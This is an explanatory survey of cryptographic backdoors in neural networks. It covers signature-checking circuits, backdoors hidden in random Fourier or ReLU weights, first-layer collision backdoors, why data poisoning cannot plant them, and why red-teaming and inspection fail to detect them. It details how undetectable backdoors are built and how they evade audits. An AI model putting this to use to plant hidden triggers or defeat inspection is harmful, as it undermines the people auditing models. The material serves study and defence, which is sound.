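Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the signature-based backdoor for image classifiers and measured its effect on performance. They hid a message and its signature in the least significant bits of chosen pixels, where people can't see them. A decoder extracts both, and a verifier checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the verifier uses the image's true label, which is part of the message, to make a wrong label the top prediction.

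They tested a standard network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, accuracy was 92.26% for the clean model and 0.80% when the images carried valid signatures. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 80.11% to 1.03%. When they put the signature at the wrong pixel positions, accuracy stayed the same, and a single wrong pixel was enough to keep the backdoor from triggering.

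Signatures can be too large for the input and slow to decode. An Ed25519 signature fits into the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, but one from Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, takes about 19,000 bits, too many to fit. On ImageNet, decoding a Dilithium2 signature took up to 25.8 times as long as an ordinary classification by ResNet-18. This ratio was lower for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect parallel decoding to reduce it.

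In their procedure the decoder runs on every image, triggered or not, so the delay would show up in ordinary use. The definition of black-box undetectability covers only the model's outputs, not how long they take to compute. An inspector who could compare the network's running time with that of an honest copy would have the kind of clue that led Freund to the xz backdoor.

The verifier is also a separate block that runs beside the network, so a customer who loaded only the weights into their own copy of ResNet-18 would not get the backdoor. The attack therefore suits a service that the attacker runs better than a published file of weights.

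Since one wrong pixel disables the trigger, ordinary image compression would probably disable it too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that error-correcting codes, which can recover data after some of it has changed, could make the signature construction more tolerant of such changes.

### Why poisoned data cannot plant one

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only poison the training data cannot plant this kind of backdoor through the labels of the poisoned examples. Suppose the attacker labels examples according to a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, and the trained model follows that rule on new inputs. The training program has then learned the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same program. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples,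 training will not produce a model that follows it.

In Kaneko's main experiment, four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters received sequences of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, it was a trigger if a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Random guessing would be right half the time. The attacker and the defender trained on equal numbers of examples, including 10,000 triggers in the largest runs.

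| Rule | Attacker's model, accuracy on new inputs | Defender's model, accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Secret sum of all 16 | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised many examples without finding the rule. Both rules were secret, but secrecy alone did not protect the easy one.

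The result implies that a stranger who posts mislabelled text on the web could not plant a signature-based backdoor. Someone who can edit the weights still could. Someone who controls the randomness of training, or who optimises poisoned inputs against a secret key, might also be able to, since the theorem does not cover those cases. The theorem also does not help a defender who has no triggered examples to learn from, and those may be hard to get. It concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, so it does not show that an inspector can detect a poisoned model.

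### What a failed search for bad behaviour proves

Developers and auditors often test language models by red-teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful behaviour. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that black-box methods are unreliable for finding failures that typical test sets miss, including backdoors. If a backdoor is unelicitable, the backdoored model gives the same answers as a clean one to everything the red team can feasibly try. The red team is equally likely to find nothing in either model, so finding nothing is no evidence that the backdoor is absent.

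Red-teaming can still find ordinary triggers. Suppose one model in 1,000 is backdoored, and that a good red team finds the trigger 80% of the time for nine-tenths of the backdoors, and the rest are cryptographic. About 1 in 3,600 of the models that pass would then be backdoored. A perfect red team would reduce this to 1 in 10,000, but no further, because testing cannot find the cryptographic backdoors. These proportions are invented. Nobody knows how common cryptographic backdoors are, and their share may well be close to zero.

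White-box access does not lower that limit if the inspector uses it only to search for inputs that trigger the backdoor, because the proof already allows the searcher to read every weight. White-box access does help if the inspector looks for the checking circuit instead.

### The circuit in the weights

An inspector might notice a signature check made of network units because its structure is unusual. Goldwasser and colleagues show that any yes-or-no calculation can be built from simple units. For example, a unit with two weights of 1 that fires when its sum reaches 2 computes "and" for two bits. A check built this way would sit beside the classifier and connect to it only at the input and the final switch. Many of its weights would be whole numbers, which training rarely produces.

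Eggen and colleagues call the checking logic easy to discover by white-box inspection, though they say so in passing and do not test it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also designed a check that looks more natural, using signatures based on lattice problems. It takes four layers:

1. The first multiplies each bit of the message by each bit of the signature.
2. The second takes weighted sums of the products and applies a sine function, which repeats at regular intervals and so can stand in for arithmetic with remainders.
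3. The third turns values close to zero into 1 and all others into 0.
4. The fourth checks that every result is 1.

They could not prove that this version is undetectable. It would stand out if the client had specified a network without sine functions. A client who fixes the width of every layer also leaves less room for any added circuit.

An inspector who finds the signature check can cut the circuit out, or force its switch to "accept" and watch what the model does, without forging a signature. The proof does not rule this out, because it covers only what people can do by choosing inputs. But finding a small circuit among billions of weights is hard, particularly if the attacker has obfuscated it. Further training by the client would probably not remove the circuit.

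Finding a signature check would not prove bad intent. Ngo and colleagues use one to mark a model as its owner's property. With valid signatures, their marked models gave the owner's chosen labels on all 100 test images. Without them, the models gave those labels on 14% of images for CIFAR-10 and 0% for ImageNet. In another version, the model gives useful answers only to users with a valid key. An inspector would have to ask the developer what the check was for, and could test the answer by forcing the switch.

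In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. In their white-box undetectable backdoors, the attacker hides the key in the random numbers that the training program draws and adds no checking circuit.

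## Backdoors hidden in the random weights of shallow networks

Many training programs begin by filling part of the network with random numbers. In the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker replaces these with numbers that look just as random but are correlated with a secret key.

The construction needs two weight distributions that no efficient test can tell apart from samples. Honest training draws its weights from the first, and the second has a secret built into it. Goldwasser and colleagues found such a pair for each of two simple kinds of network.

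### Random Fourier Features

Random Fourier Features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, is a cheap way to get complicated decisions out of a simple classifier. The network has one hidden layer of m units. For each unit i, the training program draws a list g_i of random numbers, one for every number in the input, and one more random number b_i between 0 and 1. The numbers in g_i are Gaussian, meaning that they follow the bell curve, here with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The unit then computes a feature of the input x:

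φ_i(x) = cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i))

The inner product ⟨g_i, x⟩ multiplies each number in g_i by the matching number in x and adds up the results. Adding b_i gives the feature's phase. The cosine goes through one full cycle each time the phase grows by 1, so only the fractional part of the phase matters. The classifier takes a weighted sum of the features and reports its sign:

h(x) = sgn(w_1 φ_1(x) + … + w_m φ_m(x))

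Training chooses only the output weights w and leaves the g_i and b_i as the program drew them, which makes training fast. With enough features, the network does about as well as slower methods that compare each new input with the training examples. Most of its weights are never trained. With 64 inputs and 1,200 features, for example, the g_i contain 76,800 numbers, while w contains only 1,200.

### Gaussian pancakes

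The attacker's replacement for the g_i comes from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, or CLWE, which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues introduced in 2021. Someone hands out pairs (y, z), where each y is a fresh list of d Gaussian numbers. In the rigged version,

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

where s is a secret direction (a vector of length 1), γ is a number no smaller than 2√d, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. In the honest version, z is a random fraction unrelated to y. The task is to say which version the pairs come from.

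Without the error and the "mod 1", d pairs would give d linear equations for the d numbers in s, which are easy to solve. But γ is so large that γ⟨y, s⟩ usually has a large whole-number part, and z gives only the fractional part, with a small error. Bruna and colleagues proved that a fast algorithm for this task would yield a fast quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vectors in any lattice. Cryptographers believe no such quantum algorithm exists.

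The backdoor uses the y's alone. Suppose someone keeps only the y's whose z is close to one half. Along s, these points lie in thin, separated layers, and at right angles to s they spread out like ordinary Gaussian points, which is why they are nicknamed "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are 1/γ apart, so if d is 100 and γ is 20, the spacing is 0.05 and there are about 80 layers between −2 and 2.

Projecting the points exactly onto s shows the layers. If the direction is off by two degrees, points from neighbouring layers overlap and the projection looks like an ordinary bell curve. In 100 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to s, and a direction that narrowly misses s gives the same bell curve as a random one, so an inspector cannot find s by gradually improving a guess.

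For use in a network, Goldwasser and colleagues make the key sparse, so that it changes few of the input's numbers. If the input has D numbers, the attacker picks d positions at random, then fills those positions of each g_i with pancake numbers and the rest with ordinary Gaussian numbers. The sparse version is still hard to detect. Anyone holding samples of the d-dimensional problem could pad them in the same way, so a program that could detect the padded version would also solve the original problem.

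The backdoor key bk is a vector of Euclidean length 2√d that is nonzero only in those d positions. For an input of 10,000 numbers with d = 100, the key changes 100 of them, typically by about 2 each. Hiding the backdoor better requires a larger d, which makes the key longer and changes more of the input's numbers.

### Turning every feature over

Backdoored training differs from honest training only in drawing the g_i from the pancake distribution for bk. As a result, ⟨g_i, bk⟩ is extremely close to a whole number plus one half for nearly every feature, for example 7.5 for one and −2.5 for another.

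To use the backdoor, the attacker adds bk to the input. This adds ⟨g_i, bk⟩ to the phase of feature i, which moves the cosine by some number of full cycles and half a cycle more. The full cycles change nothing, and the half cycle reverses the sign:

φ_i(x + bk) = cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i + k + ½)) = −φ_i(x)

where k is a whole number. Take a feature with phase 0.10. Its value is cos(2π · 0.10) = 0.81. If ⟨g_i, bk⟩ is 7.5, the new phase is 7.60, and cos(2π · 7.60) = −0.81. In a clean network ⟨g_i, bk⟩ could be anything. If it were 7.2, the feature would go to −0.31, and if it were 7.9, it would go to 1.

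Since every feature in the backdoored network changes sign, their weighted sum does too, whatever the output weights are. This turns approvals into refusals and vice versa. Training the output weights with a method designed to resist adversarial examples doesn't help, because the features flip before those weights are applied.

The layers have some thickness, so each feature is only approximately negated, and the small errors add up over m features. The proof therefore assumes that the weighted sum is at least some margin away from zero on every valid input, and it uses layers thin enough to keep the total error below that margin. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that for inputs near the boundary, the attacker could instead use standard techniques for finding adversarial examples.

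### Why an efficient test fails

The proof of undetectability is by contradiction. Suppose a fast test could tell backdoored networks from clean ones. Then anyone given m vectors could use it to tell whether they are ordinary Gaussian vectors or pancakes. They would use the vectors as the g_i, draw the b_i, train the output weights on any data, and run the test on the finished network. Gaussian vectors produce exactly a clean network and pancakes produce exactly a backdoored one, so the test would distinguish the vectors with the same advantage it has on networks. This would make it possible to solve lattice problems that are believed to be intractable.

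She never needs the key, because training doesn't use it. She also knows the training data, the b_i and every other detail of the run, and could give them all to the test as input. The guarantee therefore holds against an inspector who sees the whole record of training along with the weights.

Spectral tests, used in detection tools such as spectral signatures, look for a direction in which data vary more than they should. The pancakes have no such direction, because there are so many layers, and their weights follow the bell curve so closely, that the variance along the secret direction is almost exactly 1, as it is everywhere else. More data would not help, because the difference is in the fine structure, not the spread. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite earlier theorems showing that, for closely related problems, any method that uses only averages over the samples needs an infeasible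 amount of work.

An inspector with unlimited time would find the backdoor by trying every direction on a fine enough grid, since a polynomial number of features is enough to make the layers unmistakable in the right direction. The backdoor is therefore computationally but not statistically undetectable.

### A spike along a sparse direction

The other one-layer construction uses ReLU units, among the most common in practice, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Honest training draws Gaussian vectors g_i and sets a threshold from the data. The resulting network averages the features ReLU(⟨g_i, x⟩) and outputs +1 if the average exceeds the threshold.

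Here the secret key s is a direction with at most about √d nonzero entries, for an input of d numbers. The attacker draws the g_i from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction except s, where the variance is 1 + θ. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds λs to the input x for some fixed number λ, which makes the inner products ⟨g_i, x + λs⟩ spread more widely. Since the average of ReLU over a Gaussian with standard deviation σ is about 0.4σ, the network's average rises past the threshold. The backdoor can only turn −1 into +1.

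Deciding whether such a spike is present is called Sparse PCA detection. PCA, or principal component analysis, is the standard way to find the direction of greatest variance. Here, noise hides the spike from a spectral test. The construction has about as many features as inputs, and with so few samples even pure noise varies more in some directions than in others. When there are exactly as many features as inputs, the measured variance of honest Gaussian weights ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 4 depending on the direction, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. A spike of 1.5 doesn't stand out in that range. An inspector could do better by checking only sparse directions, but there are about 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 positions out of 10,000.

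The evidence that no cleverer method exists comes from the planted clique problem. Each pair among n points is connected with probability one half. Someone may then have chosen k of the points and connected all of them to each other, and the task is to determine whether this happened. With 10,000 points, the largest fully connected group that arises by chance has about 20 members, so finding a group of 50 would be conclusive evidence of planting. But nobody knows a fast way to find a planted group when k is well below √n, which is 100 here. Larger groups are easier to detect because their members have noticeably more connections than other points.

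Goldwasser and colleagues rely on work by Matthew Brennan and Guy Bresler that converts the problem of detecting planted cliques into the problem of detecting a sparse spike. A fast algorithm for detecting the spike would therefore also give a fast way to detect planted cliques.

They offer this construction as a demonstration and say they made no effort to optimise it. The key adds little to the effect of lengthening the input. Before the trigger, inputs have length 1 and the network's average is about 0.4. With θ = 0.5 and λ = 3, adding the key raises the average to about 1.5, but adding a vector of length 3 in any other direction at right angles to the input raises it to about 1.3, because longer inputs produce larger features in any ReLU network of this kind. An outsider would do as well as the key holder unless the threshold happened to lie between 1.3 and 1.5.

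### Honest training on dishonest random numbers

Both constructions tamper only with the random numbers, so they defeat verifiable computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let a contractor prove it ran a particular program on particular data. The dishonest company could give the bank a valid proof, because it would have run the program on the data as claimed.

The company could also hand over the random numbers afterwards. In the Fourier network, these are the g_i and b_i, which the bank already has and which the proof of undetectability covers. The bank would still have no assurance about how the company produced them.

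Cryptography has a precedent for tampering with the source of randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Dual EC DRBG, a standardised random number generator whose backdoor became a public scandal after Edward Snowden's disclosures.

### The 2026 implementation

The 2022 paper contains no experiments. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the Fourier construction in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, using two ordinary Python numerical libraries and no cryptographic software. Van Harskamp had already tried to implement both one-layer constructions in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, a 2025 master's thesis at Radboud University.

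The main model of Collins and colleagues had 1,200 features and took inputs of 64 values, 10 of which the key changed. It was right on 68.8% of clean inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean model trained on the same data. The key changed the model's answer on 86.9% of inputs. In theory, it should change the answer on nearly all of them, and they traced the shortfall to layers that were too thick. With thinner layers, the rate rose to between 99.8% and 99.9%.

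They then compared the backdoored model in six ways with what would be expected of a clean one. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference existed, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of a difference.

| What the test examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Weights: fit to the bell curve (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | p = 0.394 |
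| Weights: fit to the bell curve (Shapiro–Wilk) | p = 0.178 |
| Weights: directions of unusual variance | none found |
| Behaviour: distribution of raw output scores | p = 0.081 |
| Behaviour: share of each answer | p = 0.737 |
| Behaviour: shape of the confidence margins | p = 0.306 |

No test detected a backdoor before or after the layers were thinned. In ten further settings, the key covered between 8% and 50% of the inputs. The two tests repeated there, one on the weights and one on behaviour, also detected none.

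These results are weaker evidence of undetectability than they seem. In a pancake vector, each single weight follows the bell curve almost exactly and no direction has unusual variance, so the weight tests check for features the construction is known to lack. None of the six tests looks for the layers. Collins and colleagues also ran the tests on pairs of clean models and again saw no alarms. They offer this as a check that the tests have enough power, but it shows only that the tests don't raise false alarms. Measuring power would require a backdoor that the tests should catch.

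The models were also small. Lattice problems are hard in hundreds of dimensions, but the key occupied ten in the main model and at most forty in any other. Collins and colleagues say they chose the sizes for convenience and that these should not be read as cryptographically meaningful. They expected detection to get easier as the key covered a larger share of the inputs, and were reassured to find no such trend. The 2022 reduction gives no reason to expect one, because the difficulty comes from d, the number of dimensions the key occupies. For an input of fixed size, a larger d should make the key harder to find.

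They note that they didn't test the backdoor against an inspector who chooses each query based on earlier answers, or check whether it survives further training or the noise-averaging defence that Goldwasser and colleagues analysed. They also assumed that CLWE is hard, which no experiment of this kind could establish. The implementation does show that planting the backdoor takes no special skill or software, which makes it more important to know what the planter gains.

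### What the key is worth

In a control measurement, Collins and colleagues added a random fake key to the inputs of the main model, and its answer changed 48.9% of the time. Because this is about what chance would give, they take it as a sign that the backdoor responds only to its own key. But an outsider who has the model can change its answer without the key by adding random vectors until one works. If each try works about half the time, ten tries in a row would fail about once in 800 cases.

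Christ and Gunn observed, according to Bogdanov and colleagues, that the CLWE backdoor has a strength below 1. The formula for the features suggests one reason. Adding a random vector of length r to the input moves each feature's phase by a random amount of about r cycles. Once r reaches one half, the correlation between a feature's old and new values is below 1%, and the sign of the weighted sum is probably close to a coin toss. The key in the main model of Collins and colleagues has a length of about 6.3, so an outsider could expect to change the answer within a few tries using a vector less than a tenth as long as the key. Someone who used the weights to choose the vector should need an even shorter one.

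According to lecture notes from MIT, one advantage of cryptographic backdoors is that they work with input changes far smaller than the general bound for natural adversarial examples. But a network of Fourier features can be much more fragile than that bound requires.

The key is still convenient because it works on nearly every input at the first attempt, and the attacker can apply it without having the model at hand. This might be useful to a company that sells loan approvals.

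It would have to sell carefully, because a single treated application reveals the key. An inspector with the key could prove that the backdoor exists by computing the fractional part of ⟨g_i, bk⟩ for each feature. In a clean network, each fractional part has only a 2% chance of falling within 0.01 of one half, so the chance of five in a row is about three in a billion. A backdoored network has hundreds or thousands of features this close to one half. Collins and colleagues add that a client who keeps logs might notice the same offset recurring across unrelated inputs. The white-box guarantee covers only the model and doesn't protect the attacker once the backdoor is in use.

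The constructions are also limited to a narrow class of networks, those with a single hidden layer whose random weights are left untrained. Developers usually train these weights too, and each adjustment could shift the g_i off the thin layers that the Fourier backdoor depends on. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive this training.

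## Deep networks whose tampered weights are statistically close to clean ones

In a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Bogdanov and colleagues leave the network's first layer random and untrained so that training doesn't disturb the attacker's pattern. The developer can train any number of layers after it. As in the 2022 white-box constructions, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. But here the tampered weights are close to clean ones in total variation distance, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess which are which.

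### Collisions

The backdoor produces collisions, pairs of different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) defined a closely related failure, the "invariance-based adversarial example", in which the network treats two inputs as the same although a person would put them in different classes. An ordinary adversarial example is the reverse, a tiny change to the input that causes a large change in the output.

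Collisions matter most when software compares outputs. Many networks turn an input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar inputs should have similar embeddings. Some chatbot services, for example, reuse a stored answer when a new question's embedding is close to an old one's. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) reports hijacking such answers with a hit rate of 86%, without a planted backdoor.

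The backdoor key is a vector z with an entry of +1 or −1 for each number in the input. For any input x, the model gives almost the same output for x + z as for x. The attacker can't choose that output, so the key doesn't let anyone give the model commands. It also can't make one person's photograph match another's, because the difference between the two photographs is not a multiple of z.

The key holder can cover a photograph with a speckled pattern and have the network treat the result as the original. Adding z once changes each pixel by one step out of 255, too little to notice, so a visible pattern requires a large multiple of z. The difference between the two outputs grows with the multiple, but it starts so small that the growth hardly matters.

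### The three constraints

The theorem covers only networks whose first layer has fewer outputs than inputs and uses random Gaussian weights that stay frozen during training. Bogdanov and colleagues point to the random features method, which also leaves random weights untrained, and to a 1984 result by William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss, which shows that a random layer of this kind represents each data point with fewer numbers while approximately preserving the distances between points. They chose Gaussian weights mainly to simplify the analysis and suspect that other random layers would work too. But most developers train the first layer, including the table of word vectors at the front of a language model, so the theorem does not apply to most networks in use.

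The later layers must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they can't greatly magnify small differences or shrink large ones. The proof needs this constraint because if later layers can't shrink differences much, every close collision must already occur in the first layer, where finding one is provably hard. To satisfy it, each later layer must stretch all inputs by roughly the same factor, and the units must be leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small constant instead of turning them into 0. No later layer can have fewer outputs than inputs, which rules out an ordinary classifier that ends in ten scores. Other researchers have imposed similar limits to make networks robust, and some found that quality improved.

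The inputs must also be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255. Bogdanov and colleagues argue that computers store all data at finite precision anyway. Without this constraint, anyone could find collisions with ordinary linear algebra, because a layer with fewer outputs than inputs maps some nonzero vectors to exactly zero. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, show why the inputs must be both whole numbers and limited in range. If fractions are allowed, an outsider can shrink such a vector to fit any range, and if the range is unlimited, they can enlarge it until rounding to whole numbers makes little difference.

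### Cancelling a secret vector

Let A be the first layer, with m rows of n Gaussian numbers. For an input x, it outputs Ax, the inner product of each row with x. In an honest layer, the inner product of a row with z is typically about √n in size. The attacker picks z at random and then draws rows from the same Gaussian distribution, restricted to rows whose inner product with z is no larger than κ√n, where κ is roughly 2^(−n/m). Then

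A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

and the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for both inputs, whatever they have learned.

Suppose n = 100, m = 10 and κ = 0.002. The inner product of z with a clean row typically has magnitude about 10, while with a tampered row it is at most 0.02. The chance that all 10 rows of a clean layer have inner products this small with a particular z is about one in 10²⁸. But there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible z, so even a clean layer has about 136 such vectors on average.

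The two kinds of layer still don't have exactly the same distribution. Because the attacker picks z first, a layer that nearly cancels 200 vectors can come about in twice as many ways as one that nearly cancels 100. Let N(A) be the number of vectors that A nearly cancels and E[N] its average over honest layers. If honest training produces A with density ρ₀(A), the attacker produces it with density

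ρ₁(A) = ρ₀(A) · N(A) / E[N]

If N were the same for every layer, the distributions would be identical. If half of all honest layers had 99 such vectors and half had 101, the attacker would produce the two kinds 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, so the total variation distance would be 0.005. If the counts were 50 and 150, the distance would be 0.25.

Most of the proof therefore goes into showing that N hardly varies. Bogdanov and colleagues calculate the average of N², which counts pairs of vectors that the same layer nearly cancels. If the two cancellations were independent, this average would equal E[N]² and N would not vary. For each row, the chance of cancelling both vectors is at most 1/√(1 − c²) times its value under independence, where c is the inner product of the two vectors divided by n. For random pairs c² averages 1/n, so over m rows the relative excess over E[N]² is typically about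 m/(2n). The full proof must also bound the contribution of rare pairs that overlap heavily, and its bound is larger by a logarithmic factor.

The total variation distance is then at most

√( ½ ln( E[N²] / E[N]² ) )

which is of order √(m/n), again up to logarithms. Most of the variation comes from pairs of vectors that are almost at right angles. Each pair contributes very little, but there are vastly more of them than of similar pairs.

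After drawing the first layer, the attacker runs the honest training program unchanged. Applying the same procedure to two distributions can't move them further apart, so the bound holds for the finished network.

### What an exhaustive search would find

An inspector with unlimited time could try every possible z and list the ones that the first layer nearly cancels. In the example above, the list would have about a hundred entries whether the layer was clean or tampered. The tampered layer's list would include the attacker's z, but nothing would mark it as planted.

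The formula for ρ₁ shows that the best possible test counts the entries and flags layers with more than the average number. When m is much smaller than n, this count varies so little that the test is nearly useless. A fast test does almost as well by summing the squares of all the weights. This sum averages mn for an honest layer and about m less for a tampered one, because each tampered row has almost no component along z. The difference gives the test an advantage of order √(m/n), which unlimited computing power can improve by at most a logarithmic factor.

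Outsiders without unlimited time cannot find any entry on the list. In the example, an entry shrinks the output to about 0.002 of its usual size, while the best known fast algorithms shrink it to about √(m/n), or 0.3. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025) proved in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* that an algorithm that did much better than the known ones on closely related problems could be used to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. For Gaussian layers with bounded whole-number inputs, there is still a gap between what the known algorithms achieve and what the lattice proof rules out, and Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) leave closing it as an open question.

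Collisions in the deep network are also hard to find. The later layers cannot turn a large difference between first-layer outputs into a small one, so if an outsider found two inputs with nearly equal final outputs, the first layer must nearly cancel the difference between those inputs. A fast way of finding collisions would therefore solve the lattice problems.

### How close and how strong

The main result of Bogdanov and colleagues, Theorem 7, says that an attacker can modify any efficient training program that meets the three constraints so that

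distance from honest models = Õ( √(m/n) )

backdoor strength ≥ Ω̃( 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β) )

As before, strength compares the key holder's collisions with those of an efficient outsider. The number β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch differences. The symbols Õ and Ω̃ omit constant and logarithmic factors.

Both results improve as the first layer compresses more. For an input of a million numbers and a first layer with 1,000 outputs, √(m/n) is about 0.03 and 2^(n/m) is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Depth reduces the strength, because a leaky ReLU with the usual setting shrinks negative numbers a hundredfold, which can multiply β by 100 at every layer. Thirty-two perfectly even layers would reduce the strength by a factor of about 2²¹³, leaving more than 2⁷⁰⁰. These figures are calculated from the formula and ignore its hidden constants. In the lecture slides *Backdoors in ML*, Vafa (2026) says the construction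 has no hard limit on depth.

### Fashion-MNIST

To show that such networks can learn something, Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Its frozen first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers. A simple linear classifier trained on the embeddings classified about 89% of test images correctly, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% when they made the images greyer so that adding a scaled-up z would not push any pixel out of range. In their illustration, the embeddings of an ankle boot picture and its backdoored version were much closer than those of two ordinary ankle boot pictures.

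They describe this as a proof of concept and leave the exact distance between clean and tampered models for future work. The theorem guarantees little at this size. √(256/784) is about 0.57, before any constants or logarithms, so the theorem does not rule out a test with an advantage that large. The actual distance could be smaller, but the sum-of-squares test alone should have an advantage of about 0.16, enough to expose a supplier who provided a few dozen such models. The bound on the backdoor's strength is also weak. 2^(784/256) is about 8.4 and √(784 × 256) is 448, so the bound is about 0.02 even if the later layers are perfectly even, far below the 1 that a meaningful backdoor must exceed.

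### Attempts to find the planted vector

In a separate experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues tested how hard the key is to find, using standalone single layers with 100 inputs. They compared the size of the layer's output on the planted vector with the smallest outputs that three attacks achieved. The first attack picks the input whose column of weights is shortest. The second goes through the columns one at a time and keeps the running total small. The third computes a vector that the layer maps to zero, then rounds its entries to +1 or −1.

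| Outputs of the layer | Planted vector | Shortest column | Column by column | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

They put the strength at roughly 10⁹, but against the best attack in each row it is between 2 × 10⁸ and 4 × 10⁸. They also tried LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, on layers with up to 50 inputs. LLL finds the planted vector only if the layer cancels that vector too completely, which limits how strong the attacker can safely make the backdoor. For larger layers, they expect rounding errors to make LLL fail.

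These layers are not statistically close to clean ones. Closeness requires κ to be at least about 2^(−n/m), which is 0.001 for 10 outputs and 0.1 for 30. The planted vectors correspond to a κ of around 10⁻⁹. A clean layer with 10 outputs would contain, on average, fewer than 10⁻⁵⁰ vectors with κ that small, so an inspector with unlimited time who found one could be practically certain that somebody had planted it.

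Bogdanov and colleagues concede this. They think it plausible that no efficient test could tell such layers from clean ones, but they leave the question open. Their only evidence is that every row of a tampered layer with 30 outputs passed a test of fit to the bell curve, and that test doesn't check for the relation between a row and z. So the measured strength of 10⁹ was obtained without the statistical guarantee.

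A network could have both if its first layer compressed its inputs enough. A κ of 10⁻⁹ is about 2⁻³⁰, so n would have to be at least 30 times m, and √(m/n) would then be about 0.18. The Fashion-MNIST model compressed its inputs only about threefold, and Bogdanov and colleagues do not report accuracy for stronger compression. Precision is another obstacle, because an ordinary 32-bit number has only about seven significant digits. Rounding the weights to that format would disturb the cancellation by far more than 10⁻¹⁰ unless the attacker allowed for it.

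### Proving who made a model

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest developer could keep the same secret, z, as proof of having trained the model. Anyone could check the claim by running the model on an input of all zeros and on z, then seeing whether the outputs are almost equal. This takes two queries and no access to the weights. Nobody else can produce a vector that passes unless they can solve the lattice problems.

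Showing z works as proof only once, because anyone who sees it can repeat it. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore propose a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that you hold a secret without revealing it. They expect it to be practical because the check is simple, but they have not built one.

The value z shows who sampled the first layer, which training does not change, so the claim that it shows who trained the model is a little too strong. If someone copied that layer and trained their own layers behind it, the original developer's z would probably pass the check on the new model too.

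The check can also expose a malicious trainer. As with the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, an input and its triggered version together reveal the key, which here is z or a multiple of it. An inspector who has both inputs can then run the same two queries. Since no outsider can efficiently find such a vector, the result would be strong evidence that somebody planted it.

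## Backdoors in already trained classifiers and language models

Most models that people download have no frozen random layer in which to hide a backdoor, because training has adjusted every weight.

Training makes the theory harder because nobody knows the distribution of trained weights. The white-box proofs described so far start from an exactly known distribution, usually independent Gaussian numbers. Training changes these numbers through many thousands of small adjustments that depend on the data and on one another. Eggen and colleagues call a mathematical description of the result an open problem. Without one, there is no baseline to compare backdoored weights with in a proof, and it is hard for an inspector to tell whether weights are abnormal.

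Researchers have tried three approaches. The first scrambles every model so that clean and backdoored ones look alike. The second adds a known kind of noise to a trained model. The third leaves the distribution of trained weights unknown and offers a conjecture instead of a proof.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Obfuscation turns a program into an unreadable one that does the same thing. Kalavasis and colleagues use a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. It works on Boolean circuits, which compute on bits with "and", "or" and "not" gates, and it has to meet two conditions:

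1. The obfuscated circuit gives the same output as the original on every input.
2. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no polynomial-time test can tell their obfuscated versions apart with more than a negligible advantage.

For example, one circuit might double a number by adding it to itself, and another by shifting its binary digits one place. After obfuscation, nobody could feasibly tell which of the two was the original. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 that iO exists if certain well-founded cryptographic assumptions hold.

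The obfuscation guarantee covers only circuits that give the same output on every input. A backdoored circuit behaves differently from a clean one when the trigger is present, so obfuscation alone is not enough to prove that the backdoor is hidden.

### Live and dead checks

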